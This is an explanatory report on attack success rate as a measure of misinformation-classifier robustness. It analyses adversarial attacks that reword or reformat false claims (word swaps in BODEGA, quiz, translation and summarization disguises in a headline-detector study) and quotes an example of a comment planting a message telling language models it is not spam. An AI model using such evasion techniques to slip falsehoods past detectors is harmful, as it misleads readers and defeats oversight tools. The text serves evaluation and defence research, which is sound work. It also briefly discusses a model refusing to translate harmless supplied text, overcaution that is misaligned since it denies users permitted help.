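# Attack Success Rate as a Measure of Robustness in Misinformation Classifiers

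## What attack success rate measures and why lower is better

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or deliberate attempts to make a system fail, that succeed. Researchers use it to measure how well a classifier resists attacks. A misinformation classifier is a program that reads a headline, post or claim and decides whether to flag it as false, and attackers usually try to get a false item past it. If someone tries this with 100 false items and 30 get through, the ASR is 30%. A lower ASR is better because fewer false items get past the classifier.

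Attack success rates are easy to misread because papers divide by different totals, sometimes without naming them, and the choice of total can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. A classifier can also reach 0% by flagging everything, including true items. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* and found no universal framework with agreed models, metrics and limits on the attacker.

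### The task and its two errors

Some misinformation classifiers judge a text by its wording alone, while others look up evidence. Liu and colleagues describe the usual fact-checking system as a pipeline that picks out claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, predicts a verdict and, in some versions, writes a justification. They expect platforms to rely more on such systems now that Meta has replaced its professional fact-checkers with a system of notes written by users.

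The verdict may be true or false, or it may be one of three labels. In FEVER, a much-studied benchmark, the labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". To compute an ASR, an evaluator has to reduce the labels to two outcomes, flagged and not flagged, which means deciding where "not enough information" belongs. Suppose an attack moves a false claim from "refuted" to "not enough information". The attack succeeds if the system warns readers only about refuted claims, but fails if the system also holds back claims it cannot verify.

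A classifier with two possible outputs can make two kinds of error. It can miss a false item, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a true one. Overall accuracy counts both errors together, which is especially misleading when one kind of item is rare. If 100 of the 10,000 posts in a feed are false, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99% of the time even though it misses all 100.

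So evaluators count the two kinds of item separately. Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, a test of a detector for false headlines, use a pair of names that will serve throughout:

- false accuracy = false items flagged ÷ all false items
- factual accuracy = true items left unflagged ÷ all true items

"False accuracy" is accuracy on the false items, which statisticians call recall on the false class. The false alarm rate is one minus factual accuracy. Aldahoul and Zaki also report the mean of the two accuracies, known as balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of item equal weight however many there are of each.

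### What counts as an attack

An attack changes something the classifier reads without changing the right answer. The attacker can alter the item itself, for instance by rewording a false claim, or the evidence that the classifier consults. Liu and colleagues count 53 published attacks on fact-checking systems, of which 38 alter or invent claims, 13 tamper with evidence, and two build new pairs of claim and evidence. This split partly reflects what attackers can access. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), a study of fact-checkers that search the open web, concentrates on claims because anyone can submit one, whereas tampering with evidence often takes strong control over the sources.

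An attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer changes while the right answer stays the same. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews positive or negative. The classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labelled the phrase negative with 100% confidence. The praise is the same, so the classifier has failed. Had the new word been "dreadful", the negative label would have been correct and the attack would not have succeeded. For misinformation, a false claim must still be false after the rewording. Liu and colleagues call this label consistency, and they also ask for fluent text, so that a failure exposes bad reasoning rather than sensitivity to noise.

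A loose check on the edited texts can inflate the attack success rate (ASR) a lot. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* examined two leading synonym-swapping attacks and found that their edits often failed to preserve meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the rules so that edits better preserved both meaning and grammar, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because the rules rely on automatic similarity scores, and a strict cut-off will reject a few good paraphrases along with the bad ones. Still, the fall is so large that a high ASR is hard to take at face value unless somebody has checked the attacked texts.

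### Two ways to divide

Take a set of false items and run the classifier twice, first on the originals and then on the attacked versions. Accuracy on the originals is clean accuracy. Accuracy on the attacked versions is accuracy under attack. Two definitions of ASR are in use:

- ASR over all false items = false items missed under attack ÷ all false items attacked
- ASR over items first caught = false items caught before the attack but missed after it ÷ false items caught before the attack

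The first measure is one minus the classifier's accuracy on false items under attack. It counts every false item that gets through, including those the classifier would have missed without an attack. The second measure excludes those and counts only the false items that the classifier caught before the attack but missed under it.

A short derivation connects them. Let there be N false items, let c be the clean false accuracy and let a be the ASR over items first caught. Before the attack the classifier catches cN items. The attack removes a share a of these, which leaves cN(1 − a). Assume for the moment that items missed at first stay missed. Then, dividing by N:

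- false accuracy under attack = c(1 − a)
- ASR over all false items = 1 − c(1 − a)

The second line expands to (1 − c) + ca, where 1 − c is the share of false items that the classifier missed without the attack and ca is the share that the attack added. The two forms of ASR differ by (1 − c)(1 − a), which is never negative. The figure over all false items is therefore at least as high as the figure over items first caught, and the two are equal only when the classifier caught every false item before the attack or missed every one under attack.

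Items that the classifier initially misses stay missed when an attacker searches for a version that gets through, because the attacker can always submit the original. But if an evaluator applies one fixed rewrite to every item, the classifier may catch some of them, since a longer or plainer version of a headline may give it a clue it lacked before. If it catches a share r of the initially missed items this way, false accuracy under attack rises from c(1 − a) to c(1 − a) + (1 − c)r, where c is clean false accuracy and a is the attack success rate. For a classifier with a clean false accuracy of 60%, an r of 10% adds four percentage points.

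### Detectors A and B

Imagine two detectors, both facing the same 1,000 false items.

| Detector | Caught before the attack | Lost under attack | Still caught | ASR over items first caught | ASR over all false items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 270 | 630 | 30% | 37% |
| B | 600 | 120 | 480 | 20% | 52% |

B is the more robust detector by the first ASR column, but A is by the second. Both columns are correct. The formula gives the second column's values, 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 for A and 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52 for B. B loses a smaller share of the false items it catches, but it catches so many fewer before the attack that more false items reach readers.

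A is the better choice, at least for false items. It misses 100 of them when there is no attacker, compared with 400 for B, and 370 when every item is attacked, compared with 520 for B. B's 20% attack success rate measures only how much an attacker gains by trying.

Even for that narrower question, the comparison is a bit unfair. The 30% is calculated over 900 items and the 20% over 600, and B's 600 are probably easier, since crude hoaxes still contain plenty of clues after a rewrite. A fairer test would compare the detectors only on items that both caught at first. In an extreme case, a detector that catches only ten blatant hoaxes out of 1,000 false items, and still catches all ten after they are rewritten, has an ASR of 0% over items first caught, even though it misses 99% of false items.

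Papers can easily fix this by stating which form of ASR they use and reporting clean false accuracy alongside it. Readers can then compute the other form.

### The TextAttack convention

TextAttack, the software that Morris and colleagues released in 2020 to put 16 published attacks on language classifiers into one framework, is built to divide successful attacks by the number of items the classifier caught before the attack. Its documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* explains that the software does not attack an example the model already gets wrong, "since the input already fools the model". TextAttack records these items as "skipped", separately from "successful" and "failed" attacks. This makes it a convenient source to cite for the convention, but the convention may be older, since most of the attacks TextAttack collects predate the software and the rule may well have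 come from them.

The same page works through a run on 200 film reviews, and its figures allow a check of the formula above. The model misjudged 43 reviews at the start, for a clean accuracy of 157/200, or 78.5%. The software attacked the other 157 and succeeded on 128. ASR is therefore 128/157, or 81.5%. The model was right at first and also resisted the attack on 29 reviews, so accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%. The formula gives 0.785 × (1 − 0.815), which is 14.5% as well. (Film reviews have no false class. Here c stands for accuracy on all items, and the attack succeeds when a label flips in either direction, whereas a targeted attack on a misinformation classifier succeeds only when a false item passes as true.)

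Not every toolkit skips. In the evaluation code of OpenAttack, a rival package, the attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of all instances, and that function has no step that sets aside items the model already got wrong. What happens to such items then depends on the attack and on the data that the user feeds in. Applied to the 200 film reviews, the possible readings are:

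- 128/157 = 81.5%, with the 43 early errors left out
- 171/200 = 85.5%, with the 43 early errors counted as successes
- 128/200 = 64.0%, with the 43 early errors in the total but not among the successes

All three figures describe the same run of one attack against one model. The lowest and highest are more than 20 points apart, a gap that could make one defence look better than another when the only difference is how the rate was calculated.

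The reversal between detectors A and B also occurs in results that Morris and colleagues published for two versions of a small sentiment model. They trained one version in the ordinary way and the other on examples altered by an attack that swaps in synonyms. Training on attacked examples is called adversarial training. It lowered the model's clean accuracy from 77.30% to 61.85% but raised its accuracy under the same synonym attack from 2.23% to 29.63%.

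For a different attack, which introduces misspellings, whether the special training helped depends on the measure. The ordinary model kept 59.01% accuracy under attack and the specially trained one 52.60%, so the ordinary model classified more items correctly. Dividing each figure by the model's clean accuracy and subtracting the result from 1 gives the ASR over items first classified correctly, which is the TextAttack convention. This ASR was about 24% for the ordinary model and 15% for the trained one, so the training helped by this measure even though it reduced accuracy under attack. Both measures are fair, but either one alone is incomplete.

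### Why some papers want the number high

Many papers that report an ASR print the highest value in bold because they propose attacks, and a new attack is better if it succeeds more often than older ones. A defender reading the same table looks for the classifier with the lowest ASR. Aldahoul and Zaki, who built a detector, take the defender's view: "Lower ASR refers to better robustness".

Bondarenko and Viehweger (2024) explain in *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* that ASR typically measures how effective the attacker is, in which case higher is better, but that it also measures how robust the target is, in which case lower is better. They had four language models take turns as attacker and target. The attacker wrote misleading background text for a biomedical question, and the target then answered the question with that text in front of it. The test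 used 1,350 yes-no questions and 1,050 questions with free-form answers. In their main table, they bold the highest average ASR where they rank attackers and the lowest where they rank targets. The targets answered questions rather than flagging misinformation, so their scores have no direct bearing on classifiers, but both ways of reading ASR still apply.

Bondarenko and Viehweger warn that low accuracy under attack may mean that the attack worked, or only that the model was poor from the start. Before any attack, their four models ranged in accuracy from 0.542 for Mixtral to 0.651 for Llama 3.1 when answering from memory. They therefore also report the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack.

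The drop in accuracy depends on the "clean" baseline, which is hard to define for a system that reads background text. When the researchers supplied correct text in place of misleading text, Mixtral's accuracy rose to 0.780. If an attack then brought it down to 0.20, the drop would be 0.34 from the original baseline but 0.58 from the new one. Like ASR over items first caught, the drop also makes weak systems look more robust, because they have less accuracy to lose. The drop in false accuracy, ca in the earlier notation, is 27 points for detector A and only 12 for detector B, although A still catches more false items after the attack. Bondarenko and Viehweger found that the ranking of their models changed with the measure, and they declined to name a single most robust one.

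Their definition of ASR also shows how easily the denominator can be left out. They describe ASR as the ratio of cases in which the model is right without any background text and wrong under attack, without specifying whether to divide by all questions or only by those first answered correctly. The choice changes detector A's ASR from 27% to 30%, which is tolerable, but it changes detector B's from 12% to 20%.

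"Lower is better" also holds only when the attack stays the same. TextAttack includes a caution against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because they place different constraints on permitted edits. One attack may have a higher ASR because it is better at finding weak spots, or merely because its rules are looser. Similarly, a classifier may have a low ASR because it is robust or because the attack was weak. The ASR should therefore be reported with the attack budget, which is the number of queries, rewrites or planted documents the attacker may use on one item. In the film-review run, the software changed 15.5% of the words on average and needed 32.7 queries to find a version that worked. A limit of ten queries per review would presumably have produced a much lower ASR for the same model. The ASR also depends on how many attempts count as one attack, and on the reliability of the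 person, rule or language model that judges whether an attack succeeded.

### Detector C

A third detector, C, flags every item as misinformation, so rewording an item can't change its output. It catches all 1,000 false items both before and after the attack. Its ASR is therefore 0% under both definitions, the best possible score, even though it can't distinguish false items from true ones.

C is also useless, because it flags every true item as well, so its factual accuracy is 0%. In the feed of 10,000 posts with 100 false ones, it would put warnings on all 9,900 true posts. Neither formula for ASR reflects this failure, because both leave out true items. Balanced accuracy does reflect it, since the mean of 100% and 0% is 50%, the same as the expected score of a coin toss.

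Nobody would deploy C, but milder versions of it are easy to produce by accident. Many classifiers compute a score for each item and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more items, both true and false. Some false items that an attack had pushed just below the old threshold are now above the new one, so the ASR over all false items falls. But the classifier is no better at telling false items from true ones, and some true items near the threshold have become false alarms. A drop in ASR from 37% to 20% may therefore reflect a better detector or just one that flags more of everything, and only the factual accuracy can distinguish the two cases.

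For Aldahoul and Zaki, robustness also requires that a system not start misclassifying factual text as false while defending against attacks. To test this, an evaluator has to apply the same rewrites to true items as to false ones. Measuring accuracy only on the original true items is not enough, because a rewrite that makes the classifier miss a false claim may also make it flag a true one.

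## A detector of false headlines tested on reformatted text

In an October 2025 study, Aldahoul and Zaki tested whether a detector still catches a false headline after someone has turned it into a quiz question, a text to translate or a long article to summarize. They also applied these attacks to true headlines, so the study shows both what an ASR measures and what it leaves out. A language model alone had an ASR of nearly 100%. The same model with a database of known false headlines missed between 0.7% and 4.8% of the disguised ones, depending on the format. Much of this difference comes from the study's design, because the two systems faced different tests and the database already held the headlines that the researchers had disguised.

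### The headlines and their disguises

The headlines come from two American fact-checking sites, Snopes and PolitiFact. Aldahoul and Zaki collected 20,950 rated false or close to it and 4,000 rated true or mostly true, then randomly sampled 5,000 false and 2,000 factual headlines. The false class includes headlines that Snopes rated "Unproven" or "Unfounded", so some of the 5,000 are claims that nobody had shown to be wrong. If a detector doesn't flag one of these, it still counts as a miss.

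GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote every headline into three formats:

- Multiple choice: the claim appears among the possible answers to a question.
- Translation: a few lines of text elaborate on the claim in French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, with a request to translate them into English.
- Summarization: a text of about 500 words elaborates on the claim, with a request to summarize it.

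One example starts from the false headline that Australia was the first country to microchip its citizens. The long version discusses the scheme's ethics, privacy risks and likely public reaction as if the scheme existed.

Aldahoul and Zaki accept invented details in rewrites of false headlines, because they make the text more persuasive and the headline was already false. Invention matters more for the 2,000 factual headlines. A model that expands a true headline to 500 words may add false details, and flagging the result would then be partly justified. The researchers report that the rewrites preserve meaning, but a text can keep its central claim and still contain false details. This risk is small for their detector, which only compares texts with known falsehoods, but would be larger for one that checks every sentence.

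Each headline gets one rewrite per format (and per language), with no second try if the detector catches it. This is about the smallest attack budget possible, so the ASRs measure how often an attacker who never adapts succeeds.

### How the database version works

The language model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training. The other system, which Aldahoul and Zaki call RAG-Llama, adds a database of 5,000 false headlines. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching relevant text and giving it to a language model along with the question.

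An embedding model first converts every stored headline into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even across languages, so a Hindi paragraph about microchips in Australia should end up close to the English headline. When a new text arrives, the embedding model converts it too. The program then looks for the stored headline with the highest cosine similarity to it:

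- cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two embeddings. The value is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The program passes the new text and the closest headline to Llama, which answers yes or no to whether they match. If the answer is yes, the system flags the text as false.

A "no" means only that Llama found no match in the database. The database contains no true statements, so the system never confirms that a claim is true. It also doesn't evaluate evidence for or against a claim.

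### The same number from the other side

Besides false accuracy and factual accuracy, Aldahoul and Zaki report an attack success rate (ASR), which they define as "how effectively an adversarial input (or manipulation) causes the system to fail" to identify false information correctly. This definition doesn't specify a denominator, but one can be inferred from the results for Llama alone.

| Task given to Llama alone | False accuracy | ASR | Headlines caught | Headlines missed |
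|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 53.26% | 46.74% | 2,663 | 2,337 |
| Multiple choice | 2.28% | 97.72% | 114 | 4,886 |
| Translation from French | 0% | 100% | 0 | 5,000 |
| Summarization | 0% | 100% | 0 | 5,000 |

The two percentages add up to exactly 100% in every row, so this is the ASR over all false items. The headline counts calculated from these percentages are whole numbers. Each of the 21 false accuracies that the paper gives for the database version, across formats, languages and embedding models, also corresponds to a whole number of headlines out of 5,000.

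The ASR therefore adds no information beyond the false accuracy. Here, a low ASR and a high false accuracy are the same finding in the detector's favour, although a reader who sees both in a paper might count them as two.

Aldahoul and Zaki give the database version's accuracy on false headlines, so the ASR values below were calculated for this report by subtracting their figures from 100%. The rows use text-embedding-3-large, an embedding model from OpenAI.

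| Task given to the database version | False accuracy | ASR (computed) | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 99.76% | 0.24% | 85.25% |
| Multiple choice | 97.38% | 2.62% | 89.85% |
| Summarization | 99.30% | 0.70% | 95.15% |
| Translation from French | 97.72% | 2.28% | 87.25% |
| Translation from Arabic | 97.26% | 2.74% | 88.65% |
| Translation from Hindi | 95.20% | 4.80% | 87.40% |
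| Translation from Chinese | 96.44% | 3.56% | 93.50% |
| Translation from Spanish | 97.90% | 2.10% | 90.90% |

Dividing by the items first caught would hardly change these figures, because the system caught nearly all the false headlines on the direct question. It missed 12 on that question and 131 in multiple-choice format. Of the 4,988 it first caught, it therefore missed between 119 and 131 in the new format, which gives an ASR over items first caught of 2.4% to 2.6%.

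The system did less well on true headlines. Without any attack, it wrongly flagged 14.75% of them, more than under any of the attacks. Aldahoul and Zaki suggest that longer texts give the system more context, which helps it tell a true story from a known false one. Reformatting made the system slightly worse on false headlines and better on true ones, and an ASR can measure only the first effect.

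### What a 0.56% attack success rate hides

Aldahoul and Zaki also ran the database version with two other embedding models, jina-embeddings-v3 and multilingual-e5-large. On summarization, multilingual-e5-large has the lowest ASR of the three, at 0.56%. Its factual accuracy is 78.6%, compared with 95.15% for text-embedding-3-large.

The percentages are easier to judge as counts. Suppose the detector classifies 10,000 items, 200 false and 9,800 true, all in the summarization format.

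| Embedding model | ASR | False items missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.56% | 1.1 | 2,097 | 9% |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.62% | 1.2 | 2,080 | 9% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.70% | 1.4 | 475 | 29% |

Each version misses about one false item, but multilingual-e5-large raises about 2,100 false alarms and text-embedding-3-large about 475. Choosing multilingual-e5-large for its lower ASR would catch one more false item in roughly every 36,000 items, but would also raise about 5,800 more false alarms. Even that one extra catch is doubtful, since the two ASRs differ by only seven headlines out of 5,000, which may be due to chance.

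The paper compares the three embedding models on seven tasks: multiple choice, summarization and translation from five languages. On all seven, the model with the lowest ASR also has the lowest factual accuracy, so choosing by ASR alone would select the worst model for true headlines. Summarization is the most extreme case.

One plausible reason is that the program always gives Llama the closest false headline, however distant. An embedding model that is better at finding close headlines will find the matching one for more of the disguised falsehoods. It will also find a false headline closer to a true text, so Llama will output "yes" more often in both cases.

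Aldahoul and Zaki write that their system handles Chinese better than the other languages. That holds for true headlines, where Chinese has the highest factual accuracy of the five languages under all three embedding models. But its ASR is the second worst of the five with text-embedding-3-large and the worst with the other two models, reaching 8.38% with jina-embeddings-v3. The system probably finds fewer matches of any kind in Chinese, which would explain both results.

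How much the false alarms matter depends on how common false content is. In the test, 5,000 of 7,000 headlines (71%) were false, a far higher share than in any ordinary feed. The 2% in the example roughly matches the share of misinformation that Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports for LinkedIn, the lowest of six platforms. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports that the share in October 2025 ranged from about 1% on LinkedIn to about 25% on TikTok.

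These shares describe posts found through keyword searches, not everything on the platforms. The project, led by a non-profit that checks scientific claims, searched for posts about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, and half of its search terms were ambiguous or typical of misleading posts. It was also more likely to select widely viewed posts. Aldahoul and Zaki propose a browser plugin that would process product reviews and user comments as well as news, so a smaller share of the text it processes would probably be false.

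The choice between the embedding models stays the same even at TikTok's 25%. Out of 10,000 items, multilingual-e5-large would miss 14 false ones and raise about 1,600 false alarms, while text-embedding-3-large would miss 17 or 18 and raise about 360.

The counts are also rough because the true headlines come from fact-checking sites. They probably resemble known falsehoods more than an ordinary post about football does, so the false alarm rate in a real feed may well be lower. But most true posts would arrive in their original form rather than as summarization requests. If the rate for direct questions applied to them, text-embedding-3-large would raise about 1,450 false alarms on the 9,800 true items instead of 475.

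False alarms can mislead readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people political headlines along with a language model's verdicts. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. They could also reduce belief in true headlines that the model had labelled false.

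### A direct question is not an attack

The 46.74% attack success rate for Llama alone on the direct question was measured without an attack. Aldahoul and Zaki showed Llama the original headlines and asked whether each contained misinformation, and Llama answered no for that share of the false ones. The figure is the clean miss rate, or one minus accuracy on clean false headlines. It would not be an ASR under the definition that counts only items first caught, because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

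The figure is a useful baseline because it shows that Llama would have missed nearly half of the false headlines without an attack. The attack therefore accounts for at most 51 percentage points of the 97.72% on multiple choice. Even that estimate assumes that Llama was given the same task before and after the attack, which it was not.

When asked directly, Llama flagged 53.26% of the false headlines and 31.4% of the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 61%. Aldahoul and Zaki describe this as close to random guessing, which is a little harsh. The detector is too inaccurate to rely on, but it has some ability to tell false headlines from true ones, so the 0% on translation and summarization looks strange.

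### Refusing to translate is not detection

The task given to Llama helps explain the 0%. In the three attacks, the researchers asked Llama to answer a question, translate a text or summarize one, without asking whether the text was false. They expected it to refuse and warn the user if it recognised misinformation. Another language model, GPT-4o, then classified each response as an answer or a refusal, and each answer counted as a success for the attacker.

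This way of scoring comes from research on harmful requests. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, built the judge to test whether models refuse requests for things like malware or hate speech. Their ASR is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) uses a similar definition, the percentage of attempts not rejected, for prompts that ask ChatGPT to write misinformation. Refusal is a sensible goal in both cases because answering would give the user something harmful that they did not already have.

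OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows them to translate, summarize or classify most text that a user supplies, even if they should not write such text from scratch. The reasoning is that the user already has the text, so translating it adds little risk. This also applies to Meta's Llama, though Meta is not bound by OpenAI's rules. A model that refuses to translate false claims cannot help a fact-checker who comes across one in Hindi and needs a translation.

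The judge's instructions increase the difference between refusing a question and detecting a false claim. A response counts as an answer even if the model refuses later in the same text, and the judge must ignore whether the answer is correct. If Llama had translated a passage and added a note that the claim was false, the judge would presumably still have counted the attack as a success. In the microchip example, one of the possible answers is about healthcare technology. Llama could have picked that one and avoided the false claim about microchips, and the judge would still have recorded an answer. So 97.72% is the share of multiple-choice questions that Llama answered, which may be well above the share in which it endorsed the false claim.

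Jan and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.66% of Llama's responses. This suggests that the judge is reliable, but the annotators were also deciding whether Llama had answered, so even a perfect judge would not solve the problem.

Some evidence suggests that Llama's obstacle was the task rather than a total inability to recognise falsehoods. Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than half of the false headlines when simply asked about them. It also sometimes refuses to translate: when Jan and colleagues gave it harmful texts to translate, many of them hateful, it answered only 29.4% of the requests. It seems to refuse when a text is offensive, and a calm paragraph about a microchipping scheme is not offensive.

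A fairer test would show Llama the reformatted text and ask whether it contains misinformation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a comparable case, in which a model must decide whether a blog comment is spam, and the comment includes a message telling language models that it isn't. The right response is to treat the message as part of the material and classify the comment as spam. A misinformation classifier should likewise treat a request for translation as part of the post it is classifying. The attack would then succeed if the request distracted the classifier from the question. The share of attacks that succeeded would be a proper ASR for a classifier, and the 100% gives little idea of what it would be.

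The database version had a much easier task because it only had to say whether a text matched a false headline and never had to refuse anything. The drop in ASR from 100% to 0.70% on summarization therefore compares a model that was not asked about falsehood with one that had to look for a particular false headline. The direct question gives a better comparison because both systems answered yes or no about the original headlines. On that question, ASR still fell sharply, from 46.74% to 0.24%. Most of that improvement comes from the database, which gave the system an advantage by supplying the false headlines to match against.

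### The answers were already in the database

The database contains the original of every false test item, because the researchers made those items from the same 5,000 false headlines. The ASR of the database version is therefore the share of known falsehoods that the system fails to recognise when they are reformatted, not the share of all falsehoods that it would miss.

Recognising known falsehoods is useful because old hoaxes come back in new wording and new languages. A system that matches a Hindi paragraph to an English headline 95% of the time could save fact-checkers a lot of work. But a reader who sees an ASR of 0.70% will probably assume the detector catches nearly all false claims, including new ones.

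The study gives no ASR for new falsehoods, though its true headlines allow a rough guess. They have no counterpart in the database either, and on summarization the system with text-embedding-3-large flagged 4.85% of them. If it flagged new falsehoods just as rarely, its ASR on them would be about 95%. The real figure is probably lower, because new hoaxes often borrow from old ones and so have a better chance of matching something. Suppose the system caught 30% of them, which is a guess on the generous side. The overall ASR would then depend on k, the share of false items that are already in the database:

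- overall ASR = k × 0.7% + (1 − k) × 70%

With k at 100%, as in the study, this gives 0.7%. It gives about 8% if one in ten false items is new, and about 35% if half are. The result depends far more on how complete the database is than on how well the system handles reformatting.

Aldahoul and Zaki could have measured this by keeping some false headlines out of the database and attacking those. They had collected 20,950 and used 5,000, which left 15,950 to choose from. They acknowledge that the system could become ineffective if nobody keeps the database up to date, but the ASR doesn't show how quickly that would happen.

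The test design may also overstate factual accuracy. Llama is instructed to judge whether a text discusses the same topic as a false headline and agrees with it in content and meaning. An article that debunks the microchip story shares its topic and most of its words, so the system could easily flag it by mistake. True headlines drawn at random from fact-checking sites probably include few corrections of the 5,000 stored falsehoods. A test set of debunking articles would show whether the system can tell a rumour from its refutation, which matters for a tool that puts warnings on news.

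Having the right headline in the database also helps only if the search reaches it. The system has an optional topic filter, which sorts texts into ten categories and searches only the relevant part of the database. The filter made searches on multiple-choice items 8.27 times faster on average, but it included the right category for only 78.27% of them. For the other 22% or so, the search would skip the right headline, and the system would miss the false item unless it found a similar headline in the categories it did search. Aldahoul and Zaki presumably left the filter off for their main results, since the system probably couldn't have caught 97.38% of multiple-choice items with it on. Using the filter could raise the ASR for this format from 2.62% to more than 20%.

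### The better of two prompts

Aldahoul and Zaki wrote two sets of instructions for the database version, tried both on each task and reported the better result. They used one set for summarization and the other for direct questions, multiple choice and translation.

When researchers choose a prompt by its score on the test items, that score is slightly inflated. With 5,000 false headlines, luck alone would add only a fraction of a percentage point if the two prompts were equally good. A real difference between the prompts matters more, because one might do well on summaries and badly on quiz questions, and the reported figures would include only its good results. Choosing the better prompt also takes judgement when there are two accuracies to consider, because a prompt that makes Llama say "yes" more readily will lower the ASR but cause more false alarms.

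The choice of summarization prompt may also have affected the comparison of embedding models. If the researchers picked the prompt for its results with text-embedding-3-large, it may have suited the other two models less well, which might explain some of their 2,100 false alarms.

A browser plugin would need one prompt for every format, because the next text could be a quiz question, a translation request or an ordinary comment. The 0.70% on summarization and the 2.62% on multiple choice come from different prompts, so no single version of the detector achieved both. To get figures for one detector, the researchers would have to choose a prompt using a separate set of headlines and keep it for every format.

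## Small text edits that keep the meaning: the BODEGA benchmark

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) introduced the BODEGA benchmark in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* and revised it in 2024. It simulates an attacker who changes a word, checks the classifier's output and keeps trying until the text gets through, whereas Aldahoul and Zaki's simulated attacker never adapted. In one example, a classifier labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% certainty. After trying 26 versions, the attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the label changed to "no propaganda" with 55% certainty.

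These attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time. But many of the rewrites counted as successes no longer make the original claim, so a high ASR may make the classifier seem easier to fool than it is.

### Four tasks and four classifiers

BODEGA has four tasks, each with about 400 items to attack. The last column uses counts from *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024), a later attack on the same items.

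| Task | What the classifier reads | What makes an item non-credible | Items | Non-credible items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A news article | It comes from an outlet that journalists rated as hyperpartisan | 400 | 202 |
| Propaganda | One sentence | It uses a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving | 416 | 123 |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 405 | 205 |
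| Rumours | A Twitter thread | It starts from a rumour | 415 | 136 |

Only the fact-checking task is about whether a text is false. The label for the other three tasks has to be "non-credible" instead of "false", because a propaganda sentence may be true, some rumours turn out to be right, and a hyperpartisan outlet can publish an accurate article.

Przybyła and colleagues trained four classifiers on each task. The smallest is a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network, with about a million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The others are BERT, a language model from 2018, and two versions of Google's Gemma from 2024, GEMMA2B and GEMMA7B, which have two and seven billion parameters. The researchers ran eight attacks, all published between 2018 and 2020. Most swap words, but one alters individual letters and one paraphrases the whole text.

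The attacker can send unlimited queries and sees the classifier's numerical score as well as its decision. This is more access than a real attacker would have, since platforms reveal almost nothing about their filters. The results are also dated. They show how the choice of measure affects an ASR, but they are a poor guide to how robust a much larger model would be in 2026.

### Any changed answer, or only a missed falsehood

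BODEGA defines success differently in its two scenarios. In the untargeted scenario, the attacker tries every item, and any change in the classifier's decision is a success. The attacker can succeed by getting a false claim past the classifier, by making it flag a true one, or even by correcting its mistake. If the classifier misses a propaganda sentence but flags it after a word changes, the attack has succeeded, although the platform is better off. Przybyła and colleagues point out that an untargeted success shows the classifier is brittle but may not help a malicious user.

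In the targeted scenario, the attacker alters only non-credible items that the classifier correctly flagged, and an attack succeeds if the classifier then labels the item credible. The success rate in this scenario is the ASR over items the classifier initially caught, with "non-credible" in place of "false". The untargeted rate matches neither of the two usual definitions of ASR, because it covers both credible and non-credible items and counts changing a wrong label to the correct one as a success.

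The two rates can differ a lot for the same attack and classifier. The figures below are for attacks on GEMMA7B using BERT-ATTACK, which replaces influential words with substitutes generated by BERT.

| Task | Untargeted success rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 75% | 55% |
| Propaganda | 67% | 78% |
| Fact checking | 85% | 80% |
| Rumours | 52% | 100% |

The attack succeeded on every rumour thread that the classifier had originally caught. The untargeted success rate is only 52%, or about 216 of 415 threads, because the attack did much worse on the other threads. Of the 415 threads, 136 were rumours. If the classifier had originally caught all 136, the other 80 successes would have come from the remaining 279 threads, a rate of 29%. If it had caught only 100, the rate on the remaining 315 would have been 37%. A moderator who took 52% as the chance of a flagged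 rumour slipping through would greatly underestimate that chance.

Przybyła and colleagues don't explain why the direction of the gap varies between tasks. One possible reason is the share of non-credible items in each task. Only about a third of the items in the rumour and propaganda tasks are non-credible, so a classifier may learn to label text as credible unless it contains a few telling cues. Removing those cues may be easier than adding them to a credible text. In the other two tasks, where the classes are about equal in size, GEMMA7B was harder to fool in the targeted scenario. An untargeted rate doesn't show these differences, which is why some evaluations report a separate rate for each direction.

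### A score with three factors

An edit can also succeed by changing what the text claims. For example, the fact-checking data include the false claim that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica. Deleting "only" makes the claim plausible, so a classifier that stops flagging it has made no mistake.

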